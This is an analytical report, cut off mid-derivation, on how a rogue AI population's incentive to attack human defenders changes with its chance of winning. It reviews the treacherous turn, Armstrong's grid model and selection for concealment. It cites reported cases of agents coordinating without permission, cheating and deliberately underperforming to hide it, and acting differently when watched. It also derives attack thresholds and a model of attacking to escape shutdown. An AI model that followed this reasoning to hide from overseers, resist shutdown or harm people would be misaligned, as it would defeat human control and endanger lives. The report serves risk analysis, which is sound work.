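# How a rogue AI population's incentive to harm humans changes as its relative power grows

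## What a rogue AI population is and why its strength might matter

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can carry out a task in many steps, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, sending messages and spending money. It is rogue if it acts on its own and no person or organisation controls it. A rogue AI population is many such agents, often copies of a single model, which pay for or seize the computers they run on and can multiply. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the population outlives the task for which someone first deployed it, and an organisation may believe it has retired agents that are still running.

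Much of the writing on such populations is about how one could arise and how to get rid of it. This report is about what the population would have reason to do to the people trying to get rid of it. A small population would be unwise to attack openly, because the people it attacked would fight back and very probably win. A much stronger population might succeed, and so end the danger of shutdown for good. If that is right, the incentive to harm people changes with the balance of strength, and years of harmless behaviour by a weak population would be poor evidence of how a strong one would act. Whether such a population will ever exist is a separate question.

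### How a population could form

The standard account comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In 2024 METR introduced the rogue replication threat model, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). In this scenario, a model escapes its developer's control, and its copies earn money or steal computing power to run more copies. They spread and disguise themselves well enough that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to thousands or millions of human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is the amount of AI labour that matches one human worker.

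That analysis is from 2024, and METR gave the threat lower priority than others. AI companies have since lowered its priority too. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Its 2024 revision demoted replication to a "checkpoint", and its 2026 revision dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that no longer holds up a release. These changes show that the companies think other dangers are nearer, but they don't prove that the steps are impossible. Air and colleagues, who report the changes, got models in their own experiments to copy themselves from one deliberately vulnerable test machine to the next.

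A model can get loose without breaking out of anything. An earlier paper from METR's team, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), left the ability to escape a developer out of its definition of autonomous replication because the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) may be readily available to it anyway. For example, anyone can download the weights of an openly published model.

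Money matters more, because an agent that can cover its own costs needs no human sponsor. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent as reaching this point when its expected revenue covers what it spends on computing, storage and software services. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, made a similar point in plainer terms in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He said that an AI that rents its own hardware is beyond its developer's reach, and that nobody unplugs it because either it pays its bills or the people paying don't know it is there.

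An agent can keep itself running by paying its bills, but a population grows only if it adds agents faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe this with a small model borrowed from ecology. They count an AI system as a member only if it is active and can help add further members, so weights merely stored on a hacked server don't count. Suppose that in each period each of N agents tries to add new ones and succeeds with probability q, that a success adds κ agents on average, and that a fraction μ of the population drops out because money runs out, access lapses or somebody shuts agents down. The expected change per period is then N(κq − μ), so the population is expected to grow only if q is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds two agents and a tenth of the population drops out every period, agents must succeed more than 5% of the time.

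In that version, a population of ten and a population of ten thousand grow or shrink at the same rate. If agents pool their discoveries, however, larger groups succeed more often, so a group grows only if it is above a threshold size. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's worked examples, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. A group of more than about 463 would grow, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they present the takeoff as a prediction that nobody has yet observed.

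No one appears to have reported a self-sustaining population up to December 2026, despite a year of headlines about escaped AI. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, drew the most attention. OpenAI had given a large number of agents cyber-security test tasks in separate sealed environments. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face for anything that would help them pass. NDTV's *The New Cyber Threat Is AI Agents With Too Much Power* (2026) describes a related case, in which OpenAI's agents made 15,000 edits to a German wiki. These large groups coordinated without permission, but they belonged to a laboratory, were working on tasks it had set them, and did not have to pay for their own computers.

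The later surveys also report no free population of rogue AIs. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own enclosures, but that full escape remained hypothetical. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four categories: an exploited test enclosure, a misconfigured evaluation, a fault of trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled study. Miner's article is a personal blog post and not a strong authority, but none of its categories is a free population.

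The nearest thing to a self-supporting agent may come from a deliberate experiment. *OpenLife* (2026) gave language-model agents the task of persisting in the open world. The agents shifted from writing a lot to writing what only they could produce, and from broadcasting to building relationships. This eventually brought a benefit, which the paper describes as tiny.

The absence of reports of a rogue AI population is weaker evidence than usual that none exists, since such a population would try to stay out of the news. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found AI agents significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary will do. It is therefore possible, but not very likely, that a large population has hidden from everyone.

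### Strength as a chance of winning

A rogue AI population's decision to attack depends on its relative power, which is its probability of winning an open conflict, at a given time, with the humans and human-controlled AI opposing it. A population with a relative power of 0.02 would lose 49 out of 50 such conflicts on average. The number of agents in a population is a misleading measure of its strength.

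The population's most important opponents are the human defenders, the people and institutions able to find it and shut it down: security teams at AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, police, intelligence services and governments. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American policy research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played one such group, the senior committee of the US National Security Council, during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs that emerged was attribution, because defenders have to identify an attacker before they can destroy it. The defenders are a small part of humanity, and most people could not switch off a data centre, so an argument for removing the defenders is not by itself an argument for killing everyone.

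A rogue AI population can lose relative power even as it grows, if its opponents' power grows faster. If the population doubles while its opponents quadruple the AI labour they put into hunting it, its chance of surviving may well be worse. A larger population may also be easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka keep the rate of loss constant in their model, but they note that a natural extension would let it rise with population size for this reason.

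A rogue AI population could grow while its chance of defeating humans falls. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* illustrates this with a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In it, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running in November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. Over the same months, governments build systems to monitor computing power, cloud companies have to check who their customers are, and the leading laboratory, whose own models are better than the rogues, helps hunt them down. The rogues also get hold of a stolen frontier model, which narrows the gap, so it is unclear whether the larger population would do better or worse in an open fight. The scenario is not evidence that events will go this way.

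### Three kinds of harm

A rogue population could cause deaths in three quite different ways, and relative power bears on them differently.

Rogue AIs might also kill people as a by-product of pursuing other goals. In the *Timeline*, 70% of the rogue AIs do nothing but earn money, many of them illegally. If agents like these lock up a hospital's computers for ransom, patients may die, though the agents gain nothing from the deaths. Agents can cause this kind of harm even with no chance of winning a war, and more such agents will cause more of it.

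Some rogue AIs might kill people as an end in itself. In the same scenario, 3% of the rogues have destructive aims, some because a curious or malicious person told an AI to end humanity. These AIs want people dead no matter how strong they are, though their strength affects what they can do. They are so few partly because the defenders target them first.

Killing might instead be a means to some other aim that certain people stand in the way of. The population's motive to kill then depends on its odds of success, since an attempt that is likely to fail and get the population destroyed is a bad means. The argument about relative power applies to killing as a means.

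### Why an AI with harmless aims might resist shutdown

That argument relies on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it serves another aim, not for its own sake. People have an instrumental reason to carry umbrellas, for example, because they want to stay dry. The usual example in writing about AI is a chess-playing robot. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used it to argue that even such a harmless-seeming machine would be dangerous without special precautions.

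Suppose a robot's only aim is to play good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live and it has no fear of death. Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to his friends, while adult audiences argued against it furiously.

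The same aim gives the robot a reason to acquire resources. It needs computing power to run, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) on Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems. Copies of itself in several places would make the loss of any one less serious, which already gives a chess robot some reason to become a population. Omohundro also reasoned, in a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), that if the robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will form the aim of stopping the roboticist permanently. This is the simplest form of harm as a means, and it involves no malice. The passage doesn't consider the robot's chance of success, which matters because a robot that tried this and failed would play no more chess.

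The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this example in *The superintelligent will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow later asked what decision theory implies about an agent whose desires are chosen at random, and found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving those desires. These biases are much weaker than a universal drive, but they may be enough here, because the argument needs only a population whose aims favour survival, not a proof that every possible AI would have such aims.

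### The argument

The case for thinking that growing strength brings a growing incentive to kill has four premises.

1. The population has aims that its survival and its resources serve.
2. The human defenders would shut it down if they could, and so they stand in the way of those aims.
3. While the population is weak, attacking the defenders would bring about its destruction, so it does better to hide.
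4. As its relative power grows, removing the defenders comes to be worth more to it than hiding.

If all four hold, a population that left people alone while it was weak would eventually have a reason to attack them, even if its goals stayed the same. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn. The attack threshold is the chance of success at which attacking becomes worthwhile to the population.

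Premise 1 can hold even if the agents did not invent their own goals. Sceptics about the incidents of 2026 point out that humans had set the agents' goals; Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them to do. He may well be right about those agents, but the chess robot got its goal from a human too. Selection could also make premise 1 true, almost regardless of what anyone intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that once copies vary and multiply, those that are better at evading detection, earning money and resisting interference will crowd out the rest. After enough rounds of this, the surviving agents would behave as if they valued survival and resources.

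Premise 4 is the most disputed. Someone can accept that a population would hide while it was weak and still deny that growing strength would ever make killing the better choice. Hiding might still work better. The population might need people to keep the power stations running, or it might be able to disable the defenders without killing them. Its many copies might also never agree to attack.

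## Why a weak population would hide

Premise 3, that a weak population does better to hide than to attack, holds only for agents that can see the danger, control their own conduct, and care enough about the future to wait. Some agents will not meet all three conditions.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of the strategy is Bostrom's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an extract from his book *Superintelligence*. In its scenario, years of data show that self-driving cars crash less often and military robots do less accidental damage as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a sealed environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out.

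Bostrom argues that this evidence fits a hostile AI as well as a friendly one, because a hostile AI cooperates until the treacherous turn and does so more skilfully as it gets smarter.

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the process into three stages. At a low level of intelligence, the AI can do only simple tasks that people want done, so it doesn't matter that its aims differ slightly from theirs. At an intermediate level, it realises that its aims differ from people's, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own aims, and that it can pretend to share theirs. At a high level, it takes control, and people can no longer correct it.

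The intermediate stage requires the most from the AI. It must want something that people would not let it have, and it must care about getting it later as well as now, because an agent that cared only about the next ten minutes would gain nothing by waiting for years. It must know who could stop it and that it would lose if it fought them today. It also needs some reason to expect better odds in the future. Finally, it must be able to keep up its good behaviour, even when it wrongly thinks nobody is looking.

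Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. In one of his variations, the AI doesn't mind being switched off, because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it trust the next system more. A single copy in a large population could be in a similar position, since the other copies would keep pursuing its goals.

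In the other variation, the AI is sincere at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Later it becomes smart enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, a rogue population might earn its living peacefully because that is the best plan it has found, and only later find a violent plan that serves its aims better. Investigators who searched its messages during the peaceful years would find no secret plot because none would exist yet.

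### Armstrong's toy model

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted to examine this story without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness". *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a small grid world that resembles an early video game. An agent called L moves around the grid and wants hearts. A shopkeeper called S wants crystals and has a machine that makes hearts. When L drops a crystal into a hole next to S, S can give L a heart in return.

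L would get more hearts by walking over to the machine and working it itself. To prevent this, S puts a wall of ice around itself and the machine. But a bow somewhere on the map shoots arrows that destroy both ice and agents. S can't ban the bow, because some of the crystals are behind ice too and L needs the bow to reach them. So S also has a kill button, which destroys L, resets it to its basic state and makes it lose a lot of hearts.

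Armstrong points out that these precautions make it harder for L to misbehave but make the consequences worse if it does. Before S had the wall and the button, L could cheat by going to the machine, without harming S. Now the only effective way for L to get all the hearts it wants is to kill S first. S has become an obstacle to L, like the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug Omohundro's chess robot.

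L will not shoot as soon as it picks up the bow. Armstrong lists five conditions for a successful turn:

1. L is able to overcome S's control.
2. L knows that it is able to, and knows how.
3. L wants to.
4. S is unaware of L's ability, knowledge and desire.
5. L knows that S is unaware, and so will not try to stop it.

If the fourth condition fails, S presses the button first. In the small grid, S can easily ensure this with a rule such as "don't bring the bow within range of me". The real world contains far more ways to do harm than anyone could list in advance, so Armstrong assumes L will eventually acquire one that S doesn't recognise.

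In the model, L could reach this position without planning to. S makes more copies of the versions of L that please it and shuts down the ones that worry it, while random changes keep producing new versions. Suppose that rudeness to other agents gets L its crystals faster, but S takes rudeness as a sign of trouble. Polite versions collect fewer crystals, and S shuts down the versions it catches being rude, so the most successful versions are rude in ways that S finds hard to detect. After enough rounds, S has unintentionally bred agents that are good at concealment, and they can use the same skills to hide dangerous aims.

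L has to become good at hiding before it becomes dangerous, because a version of L that became dangerous while S could still read its intentions would not last long.

Armstrong reasons through this process rather than simulating it. If his assumptions hold, a treacherous turn could arise from ordinary selection without any original motive to deceive. I think the most doubtful assumption, which is not part of the grid itself, is that L eventually gains enough power to beat S. S never gets stronger in the model, but a rogue population's opponents might gain strength faster than it does.

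### What changes once the population is at large

L lives in S's shop, and S knows it is there. A supervised AI likewise can't hide its existence from its supervisors, so it hides its aims. A rogue population gains little by hiding its aims, because the defenders would try to shut it down whatever it wanted. It has to hide its existence or pass as ordinary software and ordinary customers.

A rogue population also gains less from behaving well than a supervised AI does. A supervised AI that behaves well may win its developer's trust and be given more computing power and responsibility. People won't give these to a hidden population, because they don't know it exists. If the defenders discovered a rogue population that had done no harm for five years, they would probably still shut it down.

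The *Treacherous Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives two reasons why an agent might be friendly only while it is weak. The agent needs its operators' goodwill because they can switch it off, and it gets more from trading with others than it could take by force. A rogue population has no operators to please, so the first reason mostly no longer applies. The second still applies, because a population that sells its services needs customers and would lose most of them in a war.

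A hidden population could therefore still harm people. A supervised AI that stole money would reveal itself, but a rogue population could commit substantial fraud if the victims and the police blamed human criminals. It would have to avoid anything that would trigger a serious search for rogue AIs. So Premise 3 gives a weak population a reason to avoid open attacks on the defenders, but much less reason to avoid all harm to people.

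A hidden population still has to pay for computers or steal them, and a bank, a cloud company or the police may notice. The faster it grows, the more evidence it gives investigators to follow, but if it spends little to avoid notice, it will probably fall behind its opponents.

Discovery is less final for a population than for L. S only has to press its button once, but defenders against a population have to remove enough copies that the survivors can't rebuild. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini note in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, that software is cheap and easy to copy, so AIs that cooperated might gain substantial power through numbers alone. But if the defenders have the same model, they can study it in a laboratory and learn how the copies at large are likely to behave, which they couldn't do with a unique agent.

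### Blundering before learning to hide

Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build human-level AI, doubts that an AI would get through the intermediate stage unnoticed. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book and related work, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect one. In 2016 he argued that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them. As quoted on the Alignment Forum, he said that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated".

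On this view, an AI with bad aims would probably act on them before it had learned that people object or learned to pretend. People would then notice the fault and correct the AI or shut it down. Goertzel had no name for this outcome, so Baum and colleagues called it the sordid stumble.

Goertzel and Bostrom disagree about how long an AI would take to go from having an objectionable aim to being able to hide it. The longer this takes, the more chances people have to catch it. Baum and colleagues add that the outcome also depends on how hard people try, since a clumsy deceiver can succeed if nobody is paying attention and even a skilled one can fail if people are trying hard to catch it.

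Some recent evidence favours Goertzel. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.5. The model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model, but the testers could tell that it was lying. A population whose lies to banks and cloud companies were as detectable would probably not stay hidden for long.

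A rogue population that begins with copies of an advanced model would already have whatever skill at deception that model had when it got loose, whereas the young AI that Goertzel has in mind makes its first mistakes where its teachers can see them. The defenders may also remove the clumsy agents and leave the careful ones to multiply, as S does in Armstrong's model. This selection works only if the agents differ from one another, since identical agents are all liable to make the same mistakes.

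The more likely a population waiting for strength is to blunder and reveal its intentions, the more a long peace should reassure people. Suppose people know of a peaceful population that they have not managed to shut down, and think it equally likely to be harmless or waiting for strength. If a waiting population never gives itself away, five peaceful years are no evidence either way, because both kinds of population would have been peaceful. If it has a 10% chance of giving itself away each year, its chance of getting through five years without doing so is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The probability that the population is waiting then falls from 50% to 0.59/(1 + 0.59), or about 37%. With a yearly chance of 40%, that probability falls to about 7%.

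### Attacking too early

An AI might be good at hiding and still be bad at judging when to stop. It would have to estimate its chances against the rest of the world, which is extremely difficult, and it can't practise without exposing itself. If many agents make this estimate separately, the first to attack will be one of the most overconfident. One nickname for this objection is "Leeroy Jenkins", after a player in a well-known *World of Warcraft* video who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

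A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an agent needs eight years of preparation to have a good chance of winning. The agents' estimates of this time follow a normal distribution with a mean of eight years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so they are right on average. If each agent attacks once its own estimated time has passed, the first attack comes after an average of about 5.7 years with ten agents, 4.2 years with 100, and 3.1 years with 1,000.

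An attack by rogue AIs that are still weak would probably fail, and it would warn the defenders. They might then tighten controls on computing power and start searching for other rogue AIs, which would leave those that had waited worse off. If so, humanity is likely to get at least one clear warning before it faces an attack that could succeed.

This is a good objection to the idea that the first attack will come without warning, but it assumes the agents make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model with the same information may all reach nearly the same estimate, so the first attack might come close to the eighth year. They might also all be overconfident. The objection is strongest when many different models are at large and even one of them could expose the rest.

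Not every failed attack would be a useful warning. If an incompetent agent's attack failed laughably, people might conclude that rogue AIs are not much of a threat, or mistake the attack for ordinary malware. A series of increasingly serious failures would be harder to dismiss, but it would not happen if AI capabilities rose so fast that the agents went from harmless to unstoppable in a few months.

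Premise 3 withstands the objection because it is a claim about what a weak population has reason to do. An agent that overestimates its strength and attacks too early has made a mistake by its own standards. The objection does show that real agents may not follow their reasons, so a weak population could still attack and harm people.

### Having nothing to lose

Desperation challenges the premise more directly, because a desperate population might attack without making any mistake. The case for hiding assumes that hiding gives the population a decent chance of surviving. If the defenders have already found most of its computers and will reach the rest within a week, hiding offers it almost nothing. An attack with only a 2% chance of success may then be the better choice, although the population is very weak.

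One early attack could put other populations in this position. If they expect governments to respond with a search that will find them too, they may decide to fight before the search begins. The first attack would then alert defenders but also prompt further attacks, most of them hopeless.

But a desperate population usually has options other than attacking. It could give up the computers the defenders know about and try to save the others. It could also offer the defenders something in return for leaving it alone, though they would have little reason to believe its promises. A population too weak to win a war might well have better odds with one of these options, and it has a reason to attack only if the alternatives are even worse.

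A very ambitious population might gamble for a different reason. If it valued control of the world highly enough, a one-in-a-million chance could seem worth taking. But even this population would do better to wait if waiting would raise its chance to one in a thousand. A weak population attacks when it believes its prospects will not improve, either because the defenders are closing in or because they are growing stronger faster than it is. Premise 3 should therefore say that a weak population does better to hide as long as hiding gives it a reasonable prospect of surviving and becoming stronger.

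*Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the turn as the point when an AI can pursue its true objective "without risk". That is too strict, because a desperate population that expects to lose everything by waiting will accept a great deal of risk, and even a comfortable one might accept some.

### How AI systems behave when someone is watching

Even programs far less intelligent than a language model can behave differently when they are observed. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) describes digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. When a researcher tested how fast they replicated, they evolved to "play dead" during the test and speed up again afterwards. This required no understanding of the test. Selection had favoured organisms that replicated slowly under test conditions, much as S's shutdowns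 favour versions of L that hide their rudeness. The case closely matches a rogue population in one respect, because the organisms concealed their ability to multiply.

Language models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. The study also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. This makes it harder to predict from tests how a model will behave elsewhere.

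According to 80,000 Hours, METR's risk report of May 2026 found that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a small rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run without permission. METR also describes agents that cheat on hard tasks and try to cover it up. One model obtained the answers to its test, then deliberately submitted a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal that it had cheated.

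The same agents were bad at staying hidden. They made obvious mistakes and gave incoherent explanations. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic estimated that a model taking rogue actions there would get caught within days, or weeks at most. The agents also struggled to make money. Opus 4.7 was given four days of internet access and $5,000 to earn as much as it could, and across four runs it made nothing. A population of such agents would have good reason to hide, but it would be poor at hiding and might not be able to pay for its computers. These results are from the first half of 2026, and AI companies are working hard to improve the long-term planning that the agents lacked.

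A treacherous turn requires an agent whose conduct depends on its chance of winning. An agent could easily behave differently when observed without taking that chance into account. The model that spoiled its own test score was trying to pass the test, and it hid its cheating because it would not have passed if discovered. Nothing in the example suggests that it would have attacked anyone if it had been more powerful.

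For a closer test, researchers could run an agent through the same simulated task many times, with the same monitoring and threat of shutdown, and change only its chance of successfully resisting, from perhaps 5% to 50% to 95%. If it resisted much more often at the higher odds, that would be evidence of the pattern that premises 3 and 4 describe. Goertzel called for similar research in 2015, suggesting that AIs below human level be used to find out under what conditions agents turn on their creators and whether the quality of their relationship matters. Evaluation awareness makes such experiments harder to interpret, because an agent that suspects a test may behave well whatever its odds.

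## When attacking is worth more than hiding

Premise 4 holds that as a rogue population's relative power grows, removing the human defenders becomes worth more to it than hiding. The simplest way to test this is to consider a population that has a fixed chance of winning today and must either attack now or keep hiding. A real population could also wait to become stronger, and it might be able to defeat the defenders without killing anyone, but both possibilities are easier to judge once the basic choice is clear.

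### What an attacker gives up

Omohundro's chess robot sets out to stop its roboticist for good without considering what happens if it fails. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) considers AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win if it attacks, and it also has less motive to attack, because it weighs what it can expect from aggression against what it would get by cooperating.

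Suppose the robot will play another 1,000 games if it leaves the roboticist alone, 10,000 if it gets rid of him, and none if it tries and fails. With a 50% chance of success, an attack is worth 5,000 games on average, so the robot should attack. With a 5% chance, it is worth only 500 games, so the robot should leave him alone. The robot values chess just as much in both cases. Its attack threshold is 10%, the chance of success at which an attack is worth the same 1,000 games as leaving him alone.

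Shulman therefore suggests that if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, people could at least build ones whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. If the roboticist could guarantee the robot 6,000 games, its threshold would rise from 10% to 60%. Offering anything to a hidden rogue population is much harder, because nobody knows whom to offer it to.

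The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of the comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He argues that an AI must meet several conditions before the question of takeover arises. It must be able to make plans and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about what happens in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, an AI with five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee couldn't take over the world in time for that to help.

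If an AI meets these conditions, five factors determine whether it is rational for it to try:

- satisfaction, or how much it values its best peaceful option
- ambition, or how much it values the situation it would be in after winning
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win, such as lying or killing
- its chance of success
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

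In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates the factors with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend the rest of her life on the run. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on her attitudes, but suppose she rates getting caught at 0 and her present life at 60. She rates life on the run with the money at 100, minus 20 because she dislikes lying and stealing, which leaves 80. The attempt is then worth half of 80, or 40, which is less than her present life, so she keeps her job. If she hated the job and rated her present life at 30, she would try to steal the money.

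The same comparison gives a general formula for the attack threshold. Let S be the value of the best peaceful option, W the value of winning after subtracting for inhibition, and F the value of failing. An attack with chance of success p is worthwhile if pW + (1 − p)F is greater than S, or equivalently if p is greater than (S − F)/(W − F). The employee's threshold is 60/80, or 75%, when she likes her job and 37.5% when she hates it.

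Carlsmith's main point is that the best-known arguments about AI takeover leave out most of these considerations because they assume an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is close to 100%, so failure aversion hardly matters, and if it dislikes one route to power, it can take another. It will therefore attack if it sees even a slight benefit in winning. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that it has really made one.

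This AI looks much less dangerous if it might lose. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and that people would destroy both the AI and the paperclip after a failed takeover. Winning could raise its confidence only to 100%, so its attack threshold is a 99.9% chance of winning. A rogue population that wanted control of every computer on Earth would have a far lower threshold. Because two populations with the same relative power could have very different thresholds, there is no single level of strength at which AIs in general become dangerous.

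Inhibitions against harming people may still restrain a rogue population. If its members are copies of a commercial model, the developer probably trained that model not to hurt people, and some of that training may persist after the escape. Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training might be enough to deter an AI with only a few routes to power, because it can't easily find one that avoids everything it dislikes. But selection may erode these inhibitions if agents with fewer scruples earn more money and make more copies of themselves.

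### War as a costly lottery

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to AI a model of war between states that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides, A and B, are in conflict over a pot of resources, of which A now has a share q and B has the rest. War is a "costly lottery" in which A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole pot, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. If A has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the pot, A can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot from fighting, so it prefers war only if q is less than 0.4.

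If A is a rogue population, it does better on average by attacking when p(1 − d) is greater than q, where p is its chance of winning, d is the fraction of resources the war would destroy, and q is the share of resources it already has. Its attack threshold, the chance of winning above which attacking is better, is therefore q/(1 − d). For a population with 5% of the resources, facing a war that would destroy 20% of them, the threshold is 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%, so attacking can be the better choice even if it would lose almost 15 wars out of 16.

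The threshold depends much more on what the population already has than on how destructive the war would be, unless it would destroy nearly everything. If this war destroyed nothing, the threshold would be 5%, and if it destroyed half the resources, the threshold would be only 10%. If the population had 20% of the resources instead of 5%, its threshold would be 25%. A population with little to lose may therefore gamble on an attack while it is still weak.

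The value of q should be the share of the world's resources that the population can expect to have if it keeps hiding. Its current share is the right value only if it expects its position to stay the same. A newly escaped population might have a millionth of the world's resources, and using that share as q would imply that it should attack if its chance of winning were slightly more than one in a million. This would seem to contradict Premise 3, that a weak population does better to hide. But a small population with good prospects of growth has far more to lose than its present computers, so its q should be much higher than a millionth.

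The formula also assumes that twice the resources are exactly twice as good. People mostly don't value money this way. Many would prefer a certain $1 million to a 2% chance of $100 million, although the gamble is worth $2 million on average. This is called risk aversion, and a simple way to represent it is to suppose that the population values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. The population should then attack when p√(1 − d) is greater than √q, so its threshold for p is √(q/(1 − d)). In the earlier example, this raises the threshold from 6.25% to 25%.

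| Share the population has without fighting | Threshold if it values resources in proportion | Threshold if it values them by their square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 11% |
| 5% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 79% |

The thresholds in the table assume that a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Risk aversion matters most for populations with the fewest resources, which would otherwise attack with the lowest chance of winning.

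Nobody knows how a rogue population would treat risk. Selection gives some reason to expect caution, because a population that stakes everything on long shots is unlikely to last for years. But an agent trained only to maximise expected profit might value a 1% chance of 100 units of profit the same as one unit for certain.

Matthew Barnett, in a reply to Carlsmith, argued that takeover could be a bad choice even for an AI that would find it easy. Wars are wasteful, others fight back, and an AI that is at all averse to risk will dislike the chance of total defeat. If it could get most of what it wants lawfully, even small losses from fighting might outweigh the small extra gain from winning. Another commenter on the essay expected that an AI whose values barely overlapped with ours would see almost no value in the peaceful option. They disagree mainly about S, the value of that option. A hidden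 rogue population probably falls between these two cases, since it can earn money but can't openly own anything, and a court would not protect what it has.

The lottery also assumes that the loser gets nothing. A population that kept some of its copies out of the fighting might survive a defeat. If it could expect to keep 2% of the resources after losing, its threshold would fall from 6.25% to about 3.8%, so the ability to hide backups could make both attacking and hiding more attractive. The threshold would rise if defeat were worse than nothing by the population's standards, which might be the case if the defenders responded by wiping out other populations with the same goals.

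### Attacking to escape shutdown

In the lottery, the population fights to get more, while the motive of Omohundro's robot was to stop someone from unplugging it. The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the robot's motive. An AI earns a reward r for every time step it runs. While it stays peaceful, humans shut it down with a fixed probability h, the shutdown risk, at each step. The AI can also attack, which takes a one-time amount C from its reward, and after that nobody can shut it down.

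The AI values future rewards less than present ones. It multiplies a reward's value by its patience γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. With a patience of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth about half as much as the same reward now.

An AI that never attacks has a probability of 1 − h of surviving each step. The expected value of its future is therefore

r + γ(1 − h)r + γ²(1 − h)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

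An AI that attacks at once pays C and earns nothing during the step in which it fights. From the next step on, it earns r forever, so the value of attacking is

−C + γr/(1 − γ).

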